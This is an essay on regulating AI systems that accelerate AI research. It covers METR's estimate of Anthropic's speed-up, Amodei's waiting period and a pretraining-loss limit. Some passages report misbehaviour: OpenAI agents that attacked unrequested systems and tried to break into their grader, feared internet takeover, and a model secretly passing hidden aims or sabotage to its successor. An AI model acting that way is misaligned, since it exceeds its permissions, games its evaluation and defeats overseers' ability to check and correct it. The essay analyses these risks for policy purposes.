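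Lobbying is a harder problem, because each review gives the best-funded side another chance to win. McCray and colleagues suggest that public-interest groups may avoid reopening old rules for this reason. The concern is reasonable, since a charity that protects patients probably can't match a company with a billion dollars at stake, which can send lawyers to a review every year.

Companies lobby against fixed rules too. They fought Colorado's act although it had no sunset clause, and they defeated SB 1047 before it became law. A scheduled review at least happens in the open, with a record that journalists and courts can check. It also helps to have one body judge the evidence and another make the decision, because officials who want to loosen a limit must then explain publicly why they are ignoring the scientists. Legislators could also pay for someone to represent patients or consumers at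 each review, and hold reviews every three years for rules that don't go out of date quickly.

Even with those protections, a regulator will sometimes give in. How much that matters depends on whether restoring the rule would stop the harm. If the EPA relaxes a limit on smoke by mistake, people are harmed until the next review, when it can restore the limit. If officials wrongly lift a restriction on publishing the weights of a dangerous model, a developer may publish them before the next review, and restoring the restriction would not undo that. For a restriction like this, drafters should let officials revise the tests and the numbers easily, but require a legislative vote to remove the restriction itself.

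## Applying the steps to AI systems that do AI research

AI companies now use their own models to help build better ones. If each model speeds up the work on its successor, progress could keep accelerating, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Legislators have to decide whether to limit how fast companies may do this, but a few companies hold most of the relevant evidence.

Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, according to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models managed this about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. They still can't build a successor without people, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks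 they could soon, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping with the research. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for tools to manage the speed of development, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*.

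### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks from August 12, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

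Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, whose results someone can grade. The team said it would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other reasonable assumptions about how hard the tasks are, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. An index like this ranks models more reliably than it measures the distance between them. A rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 140 to 150, so the estimated speedup depends partly on how the researchers built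 the scale.

When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than rivals' models.

METR could not publish most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic removed it under its right to remove confidential information, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to say when a finding depended on something readers could not see. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

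Anthropic's reason for not publishing is fair, since if every competitor learned from the report how to accelerate, the problem it describes would get worse. But that doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a government that can keep it secret. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) urges Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

### Anthropic's own measurements

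In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

In September Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz. A system card for one of its Haiku models later gave a figure of about 1.7, which METR's team raised to 1.9 by adding newer internal models. People outside the company could not have seen the full change, because the public models alone were consistent with one jump and otherwise steady progress.

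The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company will declare "dramatic acceleration" when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it might be about to meet this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company already has.

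METR also reviewed the company's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had found that the evidence in an earlier report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey. Even when a company publishes a risk report, readers may still need a reviewer with access to the data to tell them how much it proves.

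### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It thinks other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was the largest of these.

If AI is the cause, it must be making individual researchers far more than twice as productive. In Cotra's reasoning, a model's capability depends on how much computing the developer uses to train it and how efficiently. If computing grows at its usual rate and total progress doubles, efficiency has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Efficiency gains come from researchers' labour and from computing for experiments. If those matter equally, the rate of efficiency gains rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by a factor of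 four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas become harder to find.

Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives AI less than half the credit. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, counting only the computing used for experiments. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more of this computing. If both labour and experiment computing double, progress doubles too, and the extra computing deserves 45 percent of the credit. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this, because experiments use separate computing. If Tadepalli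 is right, limiting research computing would slow progress more reliably than limiting which models may do research.

Even if AI soon does all AI research, progress may not keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. He now expects full automation sooner than he did before, but thinks a shortage of computing for experiments could still weaken the second step. He considers an "intelligence explosion" far from inevitable.

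A sudden acceleration has also happened before, with a more ordinary cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in its index nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason at length. But METR's comparison starts in March 2024, so the recent acceleration is in addition to the earlier one. Doubters have also been surprised lately. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

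### Amodei's speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposes five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in each company, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models generally. The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to make this period last 60 to 90 days.

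Anthropic has adopted a shorter version "as an experiment". For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment and finds it so inadequate that he is nearly speechless.

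The wait delays research by less than its own length because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. In a 14-day wait, researchers finish what would have taken 14 ÷ 1.5 = 9.3 days with the new model, so they lose less than five days. In a 90-day wait, they would lose 30. Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a dangerous level. Under this assumption, six 14-day waits would total 84 days but delay progress by only about 28. Investors also seem to have thought the commitment would cost little, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day.

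The waiting period would still delay development only slightly while progress is slow, and proportionally more if progress becomes very fast, which is when people would want the delay. If a company produces a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait takes up 12 percent of the cycle. If AI shortens the cycle to 20 days, the same wait takes up 70 percent. The rule also gives testers two weeks with a model before that model influences its successor.

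Anthropic separately delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the company moved staff to security and found and fixed more than 18,000 issues. These fixes suggest more strongly than the 14 days do that the time will be useful, though the count doesn't show how serious the issues were.

### Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss

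Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of limit in November. He wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to cross each one only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a definite milestone (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

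Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gave the correct next word a 40 percent chance, its perplexity would be 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. Pretraining loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity after the first stage of training, or about 0.92 in this example. Lower values of both mean better prediction. Unlike a count of training operations, loss reflects improvements in efficiency, so a developer can't stay under the limit just by training more efficiently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate to be one of several measures.

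OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models on text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If officials had set a limit at a loss they expected OpenAI to reach in six months at the old rate, the company would have reached it in under four weeks at the new one.

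Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and get feedback. Developers can shift the loss by changing how they train or how they format the test. A limit on loss would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

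OpenAI's own models illustrate the problem:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was clearly more capable. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also had nearly the same loss while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

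Larsen and colleagues list the problems Pachocki had already named himself: companies can't easily compare their loss figures, loss isn't tied to tests of particular dangers, it leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. They add that a company could cheat. For example, it could train a model never to use the letter Z, and that model could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. They would welcome a limit on loss, but think other ways of slowing development would work better.

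Kaplan instead proposes combining several measures: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer than loss to what people fear. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to share data on them with OpenAI and others. But after eleven weeks inside the company, METR got estimates of the research speed-up that ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the relevant capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Developers can measure loss precisely, but officials learn too little from it, and nobody can yet measure the speed-up well enough to put a single number in a statute.

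### The case against a limit

Politicians most readily object that China would not wait. Amodei accepts much of this objection. He rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first, and he wants to keep American export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China. According to The Statesman, Anthropic has conceded that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. The strength of the objection depends on the length of the delay. A five-day delay per model is unlikely to erase a lead of several months for American companies. A one-year pause that China ignored could well erase it, unless Chinese developers rely so heavily on copying American advances that they would slow down too.

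Another objection is that a limit would protect the leading companies. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a smaller competitor could read as a promise that the leaders will stay ahead. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei acknowledges that some agreements between companies raise legal problems and would need government support.

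The proposals affect competition differently. Amodei's waiting period applies to models that advance the frontier, so it slows the leader but lets a company in third place use its newest model at once. A limit on loss lets every company catch up with the leader, then stops them all at the same point. Audits and embedded evaluators favour large companies most, because a team of evaluators costs about the same whether the developer has fifty employees or five thousand. Legislators who worry about competition should examine the auditing duties most closely, and could have the government pay for evaluators at small developers.

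The lower estimates, Tadepalli's point about computing, and the narrowness of the tasks METR could measure all support people who doubt that recursive self-improvement is near. If these people are right, a limit would delay useful products and prevent little harm. Their argument is weaker against a rule that becomes more burdensome only if models start to arrive much faster.

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes that his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, even a month's delay in AI research means many more deaths. But slower AI research delays a treatment only if AI progress is the bottleneck. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the typical drug candidate spends seven to eight years in trials and review, and he expects the number of AI-designed drugs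 to overwhelm regulators. Faster drug approval might then save patients more time than they would lose from a short wait in AI research.

### What would become hard to reverse

Companies can still stop using AI for research because the models run on their own computers, and Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leading company will change its plans. If officials wait a month or two, the practice itself will probably not be much harder to stop.

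If an AI system discovers a cheaper way to train models, a later law can forbid the method but can't make researchers forget it, and they take it with them when they change jobs. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the computing power developers need to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Each year of faster research therefore lets more developers build models with dangerous capabilities, including some developers that a later law may not reach.

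Research habits also change. One Anthropic employee told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. A laboratory that has planned its work around this would have to give up much of that work to go back. More seriously, a model with hidden bad aims could help train its successor and pass those aims on. If people then rely on related models to check the work, they may never find out.

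Forecasters disagree about how soon these losses would become large. Cotra warns that simply extending the trend leads to superintelligence within a year, while Davidson thinks shortages of computing power might slow progress. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Someone who accepts the faster forecasts will think *e* is small for a two-month wait and very large for a two-year one, while someone who expects a bottleneck will think it is modest for both.

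The wait in this estimate is the whole time until a rule could take effect, including the time needed to pass it. A six-month study followed by eighteen months of legislation is a two-year wait. Legislators who are unsure about *e* can shorten the wait by passing a law now that takes effect only when evidence arrives.

### What a rule would fix in place

The length of a waiting period needn't be hard to change if a regulator can set it. The definitions are likely to last longer. Companies would need to know which models advance the frontier, when training has ended and which research counts as improving capabilities. Many experiments make a model both safer and more capable. Once auditors and courts had settled how to classify these experiments, companies would arrange their research to fit.

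A limit on loss would probably age worst. Developers would move money and staff into reinforcement learning, so loss would become less informative just as more people came to depend on it. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations became outdated in much the same way, and Kaplan's figures show that this is already happening to loss. A law could require companies to report loss without setting a limit on it.

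Repeal might also be difficult because critics want opposite things, as with Section 230. Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is far too weak, while people worried about China may want no wait.

The companies that hold the evidence would have good commercial reasons to release data showing that a limit was needless and to withhold data showing that it was needed. So officials estimating *r* should worry at least as much about losing a useful limit as about keeping a needless one. They should hear arguments for loosening a limit only from a company that has given an independent reviewer all its data, including any that supports the limit.

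### Which facts would change the decision

Some of the missing facts would favour one response over another, and someone could collect most of them within months:

| Question | Who could answer it | How the answer matters |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster do researchers work with a new model than with the last one? | The developer, with outside evaluators | A large gain strengthens the case for a waiting period |
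| How much of the speed-up comes from extra computing for experiments? | The developer, with an auditor checking its records | A large share favours limiting research computing instead |
| Would anyone notice if a model sabotaged its successor? | Evaluators, by planting faults and seeing who finds them | Poor detection favours a longer wait or a pause |
| How far behind are foreign developers, and could anyone verify a pause? | Governments | A short lead or weak verification counts against a long pause |
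| What safety work would the extra time allow? | Developers and outside researchers, from a list they publish beforehand | If nobody can name any, delay has little value |

Anthropic's 14-day wait could help with the first question. When it ends, the company could give the new model to half of its research teams, chosen by lottery, and to the rest two weeks later. Evaluators would then compare how many planned experiments each group had finished. The comparison would be rough, because teams share results and an extra experiment may not lead to a discovery. It would still be much better evidence than a poll of staff, and the only drawback would be a further two-week delay for half the company.

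Embedded evaluators are best placed to collect the rest. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks, and Anthropic has begun working with some. If legislators copy this arrangement, METR's experience suggests they should let companies keep secrets out of the public report but require them to give the government an unredacted version.

### Four possible responses

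Under a disclosure-only rule, companies would report their loss, index scores, use of AI in research and when each new model became available to most employees. Officials would learn how fast capabilities were growing inside the companies and whether AI was the cause. The rule would be fairly easy to repeal, since little besides some auditing work would depend on it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma to explain that Anthropic supported only disclosure at first because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take. He now thinks the evidence justifies binding rules. Disclosure alone is the best choice for someone who expects little harm to become locked in while a legislature deliberates, but if a crisis came within a year, it would mostly keep officials informed without giving them the power to prevent it.

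With a trigger, legislators would pass a limit now that took effect only after a named finding, such as an outside panel's conclusion that AI had doubled the pace of progress. Setting it up would require the same data as disclosure, and companies would lose little if the finding never came. But whether the limit took effect would again depend mostly on the standard of proof, since METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 neither proves a doubling nor rules one out. The panel could also consider whether evaluators still catch planted faults, which would tie the trigger more directly to the danger.

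Under an adaptive limit, a regulator would set a waiting period of, say, 14 days and could change it within bounds fixed by law. Staggered access to each new model would show what the model added to research, and the regulator could shorten the wait without going back to the legislature. The theory of speed limits supports this approach but assumes that the regulator can observe what it is capping, which it can't yet do well. This is less of a problem for a waiting period than for a limit on loss, because anyone with access to a company's records can count days.

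**A fixed pause** would stop companies from training more capable models for a set time. Amodei argues that this made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk, though he wants to gain that time by slowing down rather than stopping. People would meanwhile learn more about existing models, but nothing about the next ones. A pause would also be harder to reverse than its end date suggests. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes Anthropic's warning that companies could use the time under pretraining limits to find better ways to train. After a year-long pause, the first new models could be a much larger step than usual because companies would have saved up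 ideas and new chips.

| | A needless rule would be easy to remove | A needless rule would be hard to remove |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm becomes locked in before a later rule could start** | Disclosure; a limit gains little | Disclosure; a limit is a poor bet |
| **Much harm becomes locked in** | An adaptive limit now | A trigger now; an immediate limit only for those who think the harm likely or severe enough to justify a permanent rule |

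A fixed pause is not in the table because *e* and *r* are not enough to justify it. Its supporters also have to believe that the danger is close, that the main rivals would stop too, and that researchers have specific work to do in the meantime. Someone who believes all three has a reasonable case for a pause, but anyone who doubts that the rivals would stop should work on verification first.

Mandatory disclosure combined with a trigger for an adjustable waiting period works best across the four boxes. If self-improvement stalls, the trigger goes unused and companies have mainly paid for reporting. If it speeds up, officials don't have to start drafting rules while it is happening. The main weakness is that a panel might reach its finding too late, since access to company data may need to be arranged well in advance. METR's staff could examine Anthropic's October data only because the company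 had agreed months earlier to give them access.

Legislators who take that risk seriously could start with a 14-day wait now and use the trigger only to lengthen it to 60 or 90 days. If the earlier assumption is roughly right, the 14-day wait would today set progress back by a few days per model. They could let the wait expire after two years unless they renewed it, but keep the reporting duty in force so that they would vote on renewal knowing how fast the companies had been moving.
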